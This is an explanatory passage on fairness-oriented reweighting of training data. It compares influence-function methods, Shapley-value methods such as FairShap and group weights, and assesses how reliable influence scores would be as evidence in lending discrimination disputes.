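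Li and Liu suspect that unfairness comes from wrong labels, such as those on qualified people who were refused, and they want to reduce the weight of such records. But the programme doesn't check whether a label is wrong. A record can lose its weight because it is unusual, just as 10 has the most influence in the list of four numbers whether or not it was mistyped.

### Editing a model without retraining

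Retraining can be expensive, and the influence function already estimates where the parameters would end up. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a paper from 2022, therefore skip the retraining and move the parameters directly. They rank the training records by how much each one widens the stand-in gap and take the worst, the set D. They then add the estimated effect of deleting them:

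$$\hat\theta_{\text{fair}} = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in D} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The method enlarges D step by step and stops when the gap on the reference set no longer shrinks. It also multiplies the correction by a scaling factor, which Sattigeri and colleagues choose using the same data.

Removing the estimated influence of the 500 worst records cut the demographic parity gap from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult and from 0.22 to 0.01 on data about public health insurance in California. In a third test, on recognising toxic online comments, the gap between comments annotated as being about Muslims and all other comments fell from 0.17 to 0.03. All three gaps were measured on separate test data.

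Sattigeri and colleagues also applied the method to classifiers that detect toxic comments using BERT, a language model. With the simplest classifier, the method reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.246 to 0.011, while a penalty for unfairness during training reduced it only to 0.185. The method also lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments, from 58.4 to 57.1 per cent. This loss is small, but the original classifier was only 8.4 percentage points better than guessing, which would score 50 per cent.

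Sattigeri and colleagues restrict the weights to 0 and 1 because a weight of 0 is easy to interpret, as it means the developer trains without that record. They expected that searching freely for the weights that minimise the gap would give weights that are hard to interpret and a model that is inaccurate.

However, their method doesn't do that. In the four-number example, editing the mean gives 2.5, whereas recalculating it without the 10 gives 2. A lender that edited its model and told a regulator "we trained without these 500 records" would be wrong, because no training run produced the model it uses. The lender could make the statement true by retraining once without those records, but it would then have to measure the gap again. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the published experiments, because the code is proprietary.

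*Influence Based Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ghosh, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2023) later brought several weighting schemes for editing trained models into a common framework.

### Comparing a record's effects on two groups

Yang and colleagues' method, IFFair, starts from each group's losses instead of a particular fairness metric. For every training record, it estimates how deleting the record would change each group's total loss. If deleting an old refusal would make the model's predictions better for women and worse for men, IFFair treats that record as a source of bias.

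The method has two variants. "Uniform" selects only records whose deletion would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the other, like this refusal. It gives them all the same weight, between 0 and 1, chosen to reduce several fairness gaps at once without losing more than a set amount of accuracy. "Diverse" selects every record whose deletion would help the disadvantaged group more than the other group, or hurt it less. It gives each record its own weight, using a linear programme much like Li and Liu's.

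The Uniform weights are easier to explain, since the lender has to give only one number and a list of the records it applies to. The explanation is still longer than for group weights, because an auditor has to run the calculation to check that a record belongs on the list, whereas the record itself shows whether it belongs to an approved woman.

Yang and colleagues tested both variants with logistic regression on seven datasets and four metrics: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal overall error rates, and equal false positive rates, which the paper calls "equality of opportunity". The Uniform variant cut the gap by more than half in 17 of the 28 cases, and Diverse did so in 19. Neither made any gap larger. These results are consistent with the rule that no model can satisfy every metric, because a model can narrow all four gaps without closing them all.

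The effect on predictive performance depends on the measure. With the Diverse variant, accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on data about law students, where the original logistic regression was only 71.0 per cent accurate. A neural network reached 90.6 per cent on the same data, and IFFair left that figure almost unchanged. With logistic regression, AUC, which measures how well a model ranks favourable cases above unfavourable ones, fell on at least five of the seven datasets.

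The results on neural networks were also weaker. Yang and colleagues calculated influence for the last layer only, and by their reported figures, the Diverse variant more than halved the gap in 10 of 28 cases. On Adult, the demographic parity gap shrank only from 19.3 to 17.3 points. Still, IFFair beat the other pre-processing methods in 80 per cent of the comparisons on neural networks, so the weaker results may be due more to the difficulty of the task than to the method.

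### Other ways to use the scores

A developer who has fairness scores can do more than lower weights. In *Add-Remove-or-Relabel*, Richardson, Sattigeri and colleagues (2023) design several options for people with different constraints. One of their profiles is the "protocol practitioner", who has to explain changes to others and may not be allowed to delete data or change labels. A compliance-minded lender would fit this profile.

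The lender could duplicate the records that narrow the gap most, giving them a weight of 2. It could also counteract a harmful record without changing it. For example, if a past refusal of a woman widens the gap, the lender could duplicate the most similar record that ended in approval. A developer with more freedom could delete the harmful record, change its label, or add new data likely to help. In *Fairness Without Harm*, Pang, Wang and colleagues use influence to choose which new examples to collect.

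Richardson and colleagues call weights of 0 and 2, which delete or duplicate a record, more transparent than weights from group counts. They base the need for transparency on earlier research in which practitioners disliked methods they couldn't see into, but they didn't ask practitioners to compare the two kinds of weights. On Adult, COMPAS and data about law students, deleting and duplicating records generally gave better fairness and accuracy than weights from group counts. Which of the new methods did best varied by dataset. All of these tests used logistic regression, for which the exact Hessian is easy to calculate.

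Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, do not use the Hessian. They study models trained with a penalty for unfairness and estimate how one training example affects the prediction for another person through that penalty. They get this estimate by imagining that one small training step is undone. The estimate depends on how similarly the two examples' predictions respond to changes in the parameters, which is called the neural tangent kernel.

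They then delete the records with the *least* influence on fairness and train on the rest with the penalty. On Adult, keeping 20 to 40 per cent of the data gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, while keeping less than 10 per cent made the gap large again. Sattigeri and colleagues delete records with a large harmful influence, so their method would keep a record with almost no influence, while this one would delete it among the first. To justify a deletion, a lender therefore has to state both the score and the rule it applied to the score.

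Wang, Wang and Liu write that the law often regulates explanations of why a "fair" training process works. They cite a committee that drafts model jury instructions for US federal courts, which is weak support for a duty to explain how a lender trained its model.

### How to read a score

Suppose the lender's files contain a score for record 87, an old refusal. The score might mean that lowering the record's weight from 1 to 0 would narrow the gap by about 0.04 percentage points. An auditor who relies on this has to accept several assumptions first.

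The score is specific to one trained model, and it changes if the lender switches algorithms or adjusts the penalty on large parameters. The gap in the statement is a proxy measured on a particular reference set, and it might be a difference in average predictions or losses when the regulator cares about approvals. The word "about" is needed because the score is a local approximation, which is more reliable for record 87 alone than for record 87 together with 499 others.

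Defenders of influence functions can answer that a score is at least a causal claim about the model. It predicts what would happen if the lender changed one thing and left the rest alone, and for a small model, anyone with the data and code can test the prediction by retraining. The weight of 1.6 for an approved woman is calculated from counts alone, so it provides no such prediction.

Koh and Liang give an example of what a causal claim can reveal. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten from the data. Three of the remaining four children had been readmitted, so the model wrongly classified many children in the test data. Its coefficients didn't make the cause obvious, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and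 Liang calculated the influence of every training record for one misclassified child, those four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A variant of the formula showed that the feature for being a child contributed much of that influence.

Koh and Liang had deliberately created this extreme problem. Still, a count of patients by age would have shown only that children were rare, not that these four children caused the errors.

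The causal claim is narrow. Record 87 could widen the gap even if the officer was right to refuse the applicant, so its effect doesn't show that the officer discriminated against her. It also doesn't explain why a woman was refused today, although the lender could calculate which old cases influenced her score most.

Testing the claim also requires access that outsiders often lack. An auditor with the lender's data could check a whole set of deletions by retraining the model once, but one who can only submit applications and see the results can't. Richardson and colleagues tried influence estimates designed for this situation, which need neither the training data nor the model's internals. None of their strategies consistently narrowed the gap when using those estimates.

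## Are influence scores reliable enough to serve as evidence?

Suppose an expert witness in a discrimination case testifies that record 87, the old refusal, widened the lender's approval gap by about 0.04 percentage points. The opposing lawyer could ask whether retraining the model without that record really shrinks the gap by that much, whether a second training run would give the same score, and whether anyone with a stake in the case could have manipulated the score. The answers depend mostly on the kind of model. Influence scores are reliable for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which suits tables of data such as credit files, but they are unreliable for large neural networks.

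### Why the formula needs a convex loss and a true optimum

The influence formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A strictly convex (bowl-shaped) loss guarantees that there is only one such point. Neural networks usually break both assumptions. Their loss has many low points, so retraining without record 87 may end at a different one, while the formula only describes the loss near the current one. Developers also tend to stop training early. If someone then continues training without the record, the model changes partly because it has trained for longer.

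The inverse Hessian causes another problem. For a single parameter, the formula divides a slope by the curvature, which is impossible where the loss is flat. Researchers therefore add a small number, the damping, to the curvature. With a slope of 0.02 and no curvature, a damping of 0.001 gives a movement of 20, and a damping of 0.01 gives a movement of 2. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a further repair for places where the loss curves downwards, which is to substitute the Gauss-Newton Hessian, whose curvature is never negative. These repairs make the calculation possible, but two competent experts can get different scores from the same model by choosing different damping.

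In logistic regression, the penalty on large parameters adds curvature to the loss in every direction. The loss therefore has exactly one lowest point, which standard software can find.

### Retraining a simple model

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) tested influence estimates for penalised logistic regressions trained on cancer and diabetes data. The estimates closely matched the actual changes when single records were deleted and the models retrained.

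Fairness methods often delete hundreds of records, which is a harder test for influence scores than deleting one. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that adding up single scores ignores interactions between records. For example, deleting ten near-identical refusals may change the model a lot even if deleting any one of them would hardly change it.

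Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the approximation fail. They used five datasets, including the hospital data on diabetic patients from the last section. From each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training records. Most groups consisted of similar records, or of records that all had a strong influence in the same direction, so that deleting them would change the model substantially. They then retrained a penalised logistic regression without each group.

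The scores ranked the groups well. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the two lists are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. But the predicted effects were often far from the actual size, and usually too small.

The list of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why. Each number adds 2 to the curvature, for a total of 8. The influence function divides the slope for the number 10, which is 12, by 8 and predicts that deleting it lowers the mean by 1.5. But deleting the number also removes its curvature, leaving 6, and 12 / 6 gives the true fall of 2. Koh and colleagues found that updating the curvature this way predicted the real effects well on the datasets they tried, though less well on the hospital data. The update requires inverting a new matrix for each group, which is quick for a model with 127 features.

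It would be risky for an expert to call the original score a cautious lower bound. Koh and colleagues constructed theoretical cases in which the pattern of underestimation fails, and in their experiments it didn't hold for groups whose removal reduced the loss on a test case. They also measured predictions and losses, not gaps between groups of people. Suppose the formula predicts that a deletion will raise women's average predicted probability by 2 points and men's by 1, but the true increases are 3 and 2.5. The formula underestimates both changes but overestimates how much the gap narrows (1 point instead of 0.5).

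### Retraining a neural network

Much of the doubt about influence functions in neural networks goes back to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). The researchers began with a tiny iris-flower classifier for which they could calculate the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 with a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

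They then trained larger networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. For each network, they took the 40 training images with the most influence on one test image, deleted them one at a time and continued training from the existing parameters. The table shows the rank correlations.

| | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with the median loss | Highest loss, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
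| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50 (over 20 million parameters) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The results were less uniform on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One mid-sized network reached a correlation of 0.63 for both test images, and an even higher one for the highest-loss image without the penalty. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the comparison there was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training without deleting any photographs, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68, a change that can hide the effect of deleting a single photograph.

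Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility still unclear. Bae and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation. They split the difference between score and retraining into five parts:

- retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula starts from the finished model
- damping holds the parameters close to their current values
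- training stopped before the optimum
- the formula extends a straight line along a curved path
- software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The first three parts accounted for most of the difference in every network they tested. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula is fairly accurate, but about something other than retraining. Write θˢ for the parameters of the finished model and λ for the damping. The score for record z approximates the effect of moving to the parameters that minimise

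$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here D_i measures how far the prediction for training record i has moved from the finished model's prediction. The middle term favors a worse fit to z, and the last keeps the parameters close to where they were. The score therefore estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit record 87 less well while changing everything else as little as possible. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function.

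They compared the scores with this quantity and with two kinds of retraining on MNIST. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

| | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Partial forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
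| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The researchers deleted only about 20 random images per network, so the exact figures in the first two columns are unreliable, but the contrast with the last column is too large to be due to chance. As Bae and colleagues argue, partial forgetting is enough for finding mislabelled records. It is weaker support for a causal claim in court, because such a claim would usually concern the model the lender would have had without the record.

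Influence scores may be more accurate for credit data than for images, even with a neural network. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on credit data from the scoring company FICO and on census data about incomes in Massachusetts. They compared influence scores with the effect of continuing to train with and without a record, averaged over 100 runs. The agreement was steady but never reached the level that simpler methods, which ignore curvature, achieved after a little further training. Wei and colleagues write that the approximation "may not be especially good at any point". Agreement was much worse for images and text. They also set the damping at ten times the value that Bae and colleagues used, because the higher value matched continued training better.

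An outside expert often receives the finished model and the data but not the training code. Wei and colleagues argue that such an expert can measure how sensitive the model is to a record, but not how much the record contributed to it.

With language models, a high score also doesn't show what a text and a prediction have in common. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every sentence with a particular grammatical feature, such as "himself" or "herself", from a training corpus. They trained one model with these sentences and another without, to check that the model learned the feature from them. They then calculated which training sentences had the most influence on a test of that feature. The top sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the feature. An expert who finds that a hiring model's most influential documents mention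 women would need further evidence that those mentions made the documents influential.

### Repeating the calculation

With penalised logistic regression, repeating the calculation is a weak test of an influence score. The penalised training loss has only one lowest point, so the starting values don't matter, and Wei and colleagues note that continued training and retraining from scratch become equivalent. Two experts with the same data, penalty and reference set should get the same score, apart from rounding.

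Neural networks start from random parameters and process the records in random order, so each run produces a different model. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of deleting a training image could be distinguished from this variation between runs. They used 150 training images of three digits and 900 test images, trained each network ten times with and ten times without each training image, and kept the last five versions from every run. A p-value near zero means that the effect could be distinguished, and the usual cut-off is 0.05.

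When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value for actual retraining was 0.33. On CIFAR-10, with 500 training images, it was 0.69. For most pairs of training and test images, then, the true effect of deleting one image was lost in the noise, and no formula could have estimated it reliably. Fixing the starting parameters and varying only the order of the records helped the smallest network on the digits but not the larger ones:

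| | Average p-value, retraining | Average p-value, influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.025 | below 0.001 |
| Three-layer network | 0.370 | 0.464 |
| Vision transformer | 0.786 | 0.369 |

For the transformer, the scores varied less than the effects they were supposed to estimate. So an expert who calculates a score twice and gets the same answer hasn't shown that it is right. In one of the settings Nguyen and colleagues examined closely, the average scores didn't correlate at all with the average effects of retraining.

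Some pairs did show a consistent effect across runs, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting scores only for those. Finding them requires training the model repeatedly, which influence functions are meant to avoid. The datasets were also tiny, and in a large one each record usually matters even less.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose that influence scores should also describe the randomness in training. Training on a given dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and deleting a record shifts that distribution. In a simple regression example, deleting one point moved the average prediction most, while deleting another barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A score based only on the average would miss that increase in variation.

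Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a new derivation of influence functions, based on unrolled differentiation. This method follows training step by step and tracks how a slightly lower weight on one record would have changed each step. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of this method when training runs for long enough. The proof doesn't require the loss to be convex.

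This answers the criticism that the formula has no justification in a neural network. It doesn't make the scores more accurate in the networks that Basu and colleagues tested, and unrolled differentiation still tends to do better in experiments. An expert relying on this justification would be saying that deleting record 87 would narrow the gap by some average amount across many possible training runs. But the lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant, and could fairly reply that this model might be an exception.

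### Who could manipulate a score?

A group of hospitals might train a model together without sharing patient records and divide payment by each hospital's measured contribution. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one dishonest participant in such a scheme could substantially raise its own score. Most of the honest participants' shares fell, while the shared model stayed as accurate as before and the checks for suspicious updates that they tested did not catch the change. The result doesn't carry over directly to influence scores for single records, because these scores measure how much each participant improves the model, but it does show that contribution scores can be manipulated even when the model remains accurate.

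A lender that trains its own model can influence the result more easily, because it chooses the reference set, the damping and the stand-in for the approval gap. With a neural network, it could also train ten times and submit the scores from whichever run suited it. With penalised logistic regression, it can't choose among runs, but it can still choose the penalty and the reference set. Requiring the lender to fix these choices before calculating any scores would help, as would letting the other side's expert repeat the calculation on a different reference set.

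If the dispute is about which past cases influenced an applicant's refusal, small changes in her own data could also affect the scores. Part of the influence formula depends on her data, and *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows mathematically that in a simple network this part becomes more sensitive to small changes as the number of inputs grows. A credit application has far fewer inputs than a photograph has pixels, so the problem is probably smaller for lenders.

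### What an expert could defend

For penalised logistic regression, an expert could defend the score for record 87 as a good estimate of what retraining would do, but she would have to say exactly what the 0.04 points refer to. If the reference set contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, one more approval changes a group's rate by 0.1 points, so the actual approval gap can't narrow by 0.04 and the figure can only describe the difference in average predicted probabilities. For a large group of records, she could defend a ranking ("these refusals matter more than those") but not the predicted size of their combined effect.

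She would do better to retrain the model and report the result. Koh and colleagues did so thousands of times, which shows that retraining models of this kind takes little compute. The scores can then help her choose which of the lender's 10,000 records to test, with the retrained model providing the evidence.

The formula doesn't directly cover decision trees and gradient boosting, which are also common for tabular data. Their splits jump from one value to another, so there is no slope to calculate. An expert would need a different method and evidence that it is accurate.

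For a small neural network trained on credit data, an expert could say that the finished model is more sensitive to some records than to others if she had checked by training it further with and without those records. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, 10 or 20 runs gave most of the benefit of 100. She should report both the average and the spread across runs. She couldn't claim from the scores alone that the lender would have had a fairer model without record 87.

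For a large neural network, an expert could defend influence scores as a reason to look at certain records, for instance to check whether their labels are wrong. She would find it very hard to support a claim that one record caused a gap or a refusal, because even retraining may not reveal a stable effect. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of a group of records instead. For example, she could retrain the model several times with and without all the refusals by one loan officer, and compare the gaps directly.

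## Do Shapley values give individual weights that are easier to interpret?

Influence scores can understate the importance of near-identical records, because deleting one of them barely changes a model that is still trained on the others. Shapley values avoid this problem because they also include the effect of adding each record to smaller datasets, where most of its near-copies are missing.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) treats training records as the players and the model's performance as the winnings.

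### What the value measures

Let D be the training set, with n records, and let v(S) be the score of a model trained only on the subset S, such as its accuracy on the reference set. The data Shapley value of record i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is the change in the score when record i is added to the subset. The denominator is the number of subsets of that size, so the formula averages the change over all subsets of each size and then over all sizes. The lender would get the same number by adding its records one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in the score when it adds record i.

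Suppose there are three old cases, and the reference set contains one person, who would repay. The model copies the decision from the old case most similar to hers. From most to least similar, case 1 was an approval, case 2 a refusal, and case 3 an approval. The score is 1 if the model approves her, and 0 if it refuses her or the lender has no cases.

| Order of arrival | Change from case 1 | Change from case 2 | Change from case 3 |
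|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

Case 2 has a negative value because in the last order it comes after case 3 and turns a correct approval into a refusal. Deleting only case 2 or only case 3 from the full set would change nothing, because case 1 decides the outcome. A method that only deletes single records would therefore give cases 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and 0.

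The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, set out for training data:

- Null player: a record that never changes the score gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φ_i = 0.
- Symmetry: two records that always change the score equally get the same value. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φ_i = φ_j.
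- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two others, so are its values. In symbols, φ_i(u + v) = φ_i(u) + φ_i(v).
- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the whole dataset, so Σφ_i = v(D). In the example, 5/6 − 1/6 + 1/3 = 1.

Some researchers think values for training data don't need all four properties. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) cites one paper that considers efficiency unnecessary and another that finds no natural meaning for linearity in machine learning. Without efficiency, the Shapley formula is no longer the only one that satisfies the remaining properties. The Banzhaf value, for instance, counts every subset equally and gives the three cases 3/4, −1/4 and 1/4.

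### How FairShap turns values into weights

Calculating exact Shapley values for 10,000 records would require training a model on each of 2^10,000 subsets, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by adding records in random orders and stopping each pass once the score levels off, but this still requires training many models.

FairShap, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's method, doesn't train any. It calculates the values for a k-nearest-neighbour model, which bases each prediction on the k most similar training cases. For this kind of model, researchers found a shortcut in 2019 that gives exact values. FairShap takes one person in the reference set, sorts the N training cases by their distance from her, and works inwards from the farthest. If y is her label, y_i is the label of the i-th closest case, and 𝟙[...] is 1 when the labels match and 0 when they don't,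 the values are

$$\Phi_N = \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_N=y]}{N}, \qquad \Phi_i = \Phi_{i+1} + \frac{\mathbb{1}[y_i=y]-\mathbb{1}[y_{i+1}=y]}{\max(k,i)}$$

In the example, k is 1, and the label matches for cases 1 and 3 but not for case 2. Case 3 gets 1/3. Case 2 gets 1/3 + (0 − 1)/2 = −1/6, and case 1 gets −1/6 + (1 − 0)/1 = 5/6. This calculation gives the averages in the table without going through the six orders.

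Repeating this for everyone in the reference set gives a value Φ_ij for each training record i and reference person j. To measure a record's contribution to equal opportunity, FairShap averages its values over the people in each group who would repay and takes the difference:

$$\phi_i(\text{EOp}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{j:\,Y=1,\,A=a}\Phi_{ij} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{j:\,Y=1,\,A=b}\Phi_{ij}$$

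Shapley values are linear, so the value for one group's rate can be subtracted from the value for the other's. If case 212 adds 0.0003 to the true positive rate for women and 0.0001 to the rate for men, it narrows the gap by 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points, and should get more weight. For equalized odds, FairShap does the same with false positive rates and averages the two results. As with influence-based weights, the lender needs data on people's sex only for the reference set, unless sex is also one of the features.

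The last step turns the values into weights, because training can't sensibly use a negative weight. FairShap subtracts the lowest value from every value, divides by the range, and scales the results so that the weights average 1. In the three cases, this turns 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3 into weights of 2, 0 and 1. The printed formula leaves the original value in the numerator, which is presumably a misprint, since it would keep negative weights.

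FairShap is easy to confuse with newer work. *FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2026) changes the features of training records instead of weighting the records. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) divides a model's unfairness among groups and features rather than among training records.

### Three kinds of weights on the same data

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver compared FairShap with Kamiran and Calders's group weights and Li and Liu's influence-based weights. They split each dataset at random 50 times, using 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent as the reference set and 15 per cent for testing. They used gradient boosting throughout, which combines many small decision trees. The table shows the average equalized-odds gap between men and women, with FairShap set to target equalized odds.

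| | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.185 | 0.278 | 0.199 |
| Group weights | 0.123 | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Influence-based weights | 0.185 | 0.092 | 0.161 |
| FairShap | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.036 |

The next table shows the drop in accuracy and in macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of both classes, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common one.

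| | German: accuracy | German: macro-F1 | Adult: accuracy | Adult: macro-F1 | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 69.7% | 0.519 | 80.3% | 0.680 | 66.6% | 0.662 |
| Group weights | 69.5% | 0.514 | 79.0% | 0.684 | 66.4% | 0.660 |
| Influence-based weights | 69.7% | 0.519 | 78.7% | 0.681 | 66.3% | 0.658 |
| FairShap | 68.6% | 0.477 | 79.0% | 0.683 | 66.3% | 0.659 |

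FairShap and group weights achieve nearly the same fairness and accuracy on Adult and COMPAS. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver themselves call the group weights "very competitive". A lender with data like these would gain almost nothing by replacing four group weights with thousands of individual ones.

FairShap's clear win is on German Credit, where its average gap is 0.002, about 93 times smaller than the 0.185 without weights. But this ratio overstates the improvement a lender should expect, because gaps favoring men and gaps favoring women partly cancel in the average. The paper reports 0.002 ± 0.031, a spread possible only if men came out ahead in some splits and women in others. A lender trains one model, and its gap would usually be much larger than 0.002, though probably still well below 0.185.

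German Credit is also a poor test of usefulness. Of its 1,000 borrowers, 700 have good credit, so a lender that approved everyone would have a gap of zero and an accuracy of 70 per cent, which is higher than any figure in the German accuracy column. That lender's macro-F1 would be only 0.41, so FairShap's model, at 0.477, has learned something. For age instead of sex, the paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.353 and an accuracy of 68.1 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because by the paper's definition a model with that accuracy can't have a macro-F1 below about 0.40.

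On German Credit, the influence-based weights gave the same results as no weights on every measure, including the spread, for both sex and age. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver copied Li and Liu's settings for each dataset, although they note that the method needs tuning for each model and dataset. The influence formula doesn't cover gradient boosting, so the weights presumably came from a simpler model. The German Credit result therefore shows only that one untuned version had no effect, and influence functions might still help. The comparison also leaves out newer influence methods such as IFFair, with which Yang and colleagues more than halved many gaps.

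### Deleting records and classifying faces

A lender could delete the records with the worst fairness values instead of weighting them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver removed 0.5 per cent of the training data at a time, up to 15 per cent, and retrained at each step. They compared FairShap's ranking with random deletion, influence scores and accuracy-based Shapley values. This required training 45,000 models. With FairShap's ranking, fairness improved markedly after they removed about 5 per cent of COMPAS or 10 per cent of German Credit. Influence scores worked well on Adult but poorly on the other two datasets, where influence-based weights also had little effect.

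In the other experiment, a neural network classified photographs of faces as male or female, so sex was both the protected attribute and the label. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver trained the network on LFWA, which contains mostly photographs of men, and calculated the weights using FairFace, a more balanced dataset, as the reference set. The gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women that the network classified correctly.

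| | Women correct | Men correct | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFWA without weights | 63.5% | 89.6% | 0.26 | 77.2% |
| Weights from accuracy values | 74.2% | 83.9% | 0.09 | 79.3% |
| FairShap | 78.2% | 81.3% | 0.03 | 79.9% |
| Trained on FairFace instead | 90.6% | 91.3% | 0.007 | 90.9% |

FairShap raised overall accuracy here, but results for men fell by about 8 points. Shapley values that ignored fairness also produced most of the improvement, because accuracy on a balanced reference set already rewards a model for classifying women correctly.

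Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver present the experiment as a way to use a small, fair dataset to correct a large, biased one. But they report 17,349 images in the reference set and only 9,525 in the LFWA training set. Anyone with that much balanced data could train on it directly, and the last row suggests how much better that might work. The experiment doesn't test whether a few hundred balanced records could correct a much larger biased dataset.

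### Does the number explain itself?

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver argue that influence functions fall short of what legal stakeholders require, and conclude that FairShap "satisfies interpretability desiderata proposed by legal stakeholders and upcoming regulations". Their 2024 workshop paper is worded more cautiously. It cites the same two legal works for the "interpretability challenges" of influence functions but doesn't mention legal stakeholders in that passage.

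The FairShap paper's evidence includes a table that gives each method a tick or a cross for being easy to understand for people with and without technical training. FairShap and group weights get ticks, and influence functions get a cross. Jiang and Nachum's method also gets a tick, although its weights come from 100 rounds of retraining. The ticks are based on the researchers' own judgement, and they didn't ask lawyers, regulators or lay readers to interpret any of the weights.

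In the FairShap paper's histograms for German Credit, women with good credit tend to have higher equalized-odds values than men with good credit, and men with bad credit tend to have higher values than women with bad credit. This pattern is easy to follow, but the group weights have it too. Using the number of people in each of the four groups, Kamiran and Calders's formula gives weights of 1.08 for women with good credit, 0.97 for men with good credit, 1.08 for men with bad credit and 0.85 for women with bad credit. The histograms therefore explain differences between groups, which a lender could get from group weights, but not why one woman with good credit gets a higher weight than another.

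An auditor who asks about case 212 needs that second explanation. Under FairShap, the lender would have to say something like "Among past cases, this one was unusually close to women in our reference set who would repay, and it had the right label, so counting it more should help a nearest-neighbour model approve such women." This does explain the weight, and the lender could illustrate it with the cases involved. But the lender has to work it out from thousands of distances, because the weight of 1.6 doesn't contain it. Explanation is easier in the image experiment, because a reader can look at the five photographs with the highest values and see that they are all of women.

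Shapley values have two advantages over influence scores. First, the axioms give each value a fixed meaning, the average change in a stated score when the record joins a random subset. Second, symmetry lets the lender promise the same value to any two records that contribute equally, which is especially useful in a legal dispute. The lender can't promise that with Li and Liu's linear programme, since it may leave a harmful record at full weight.

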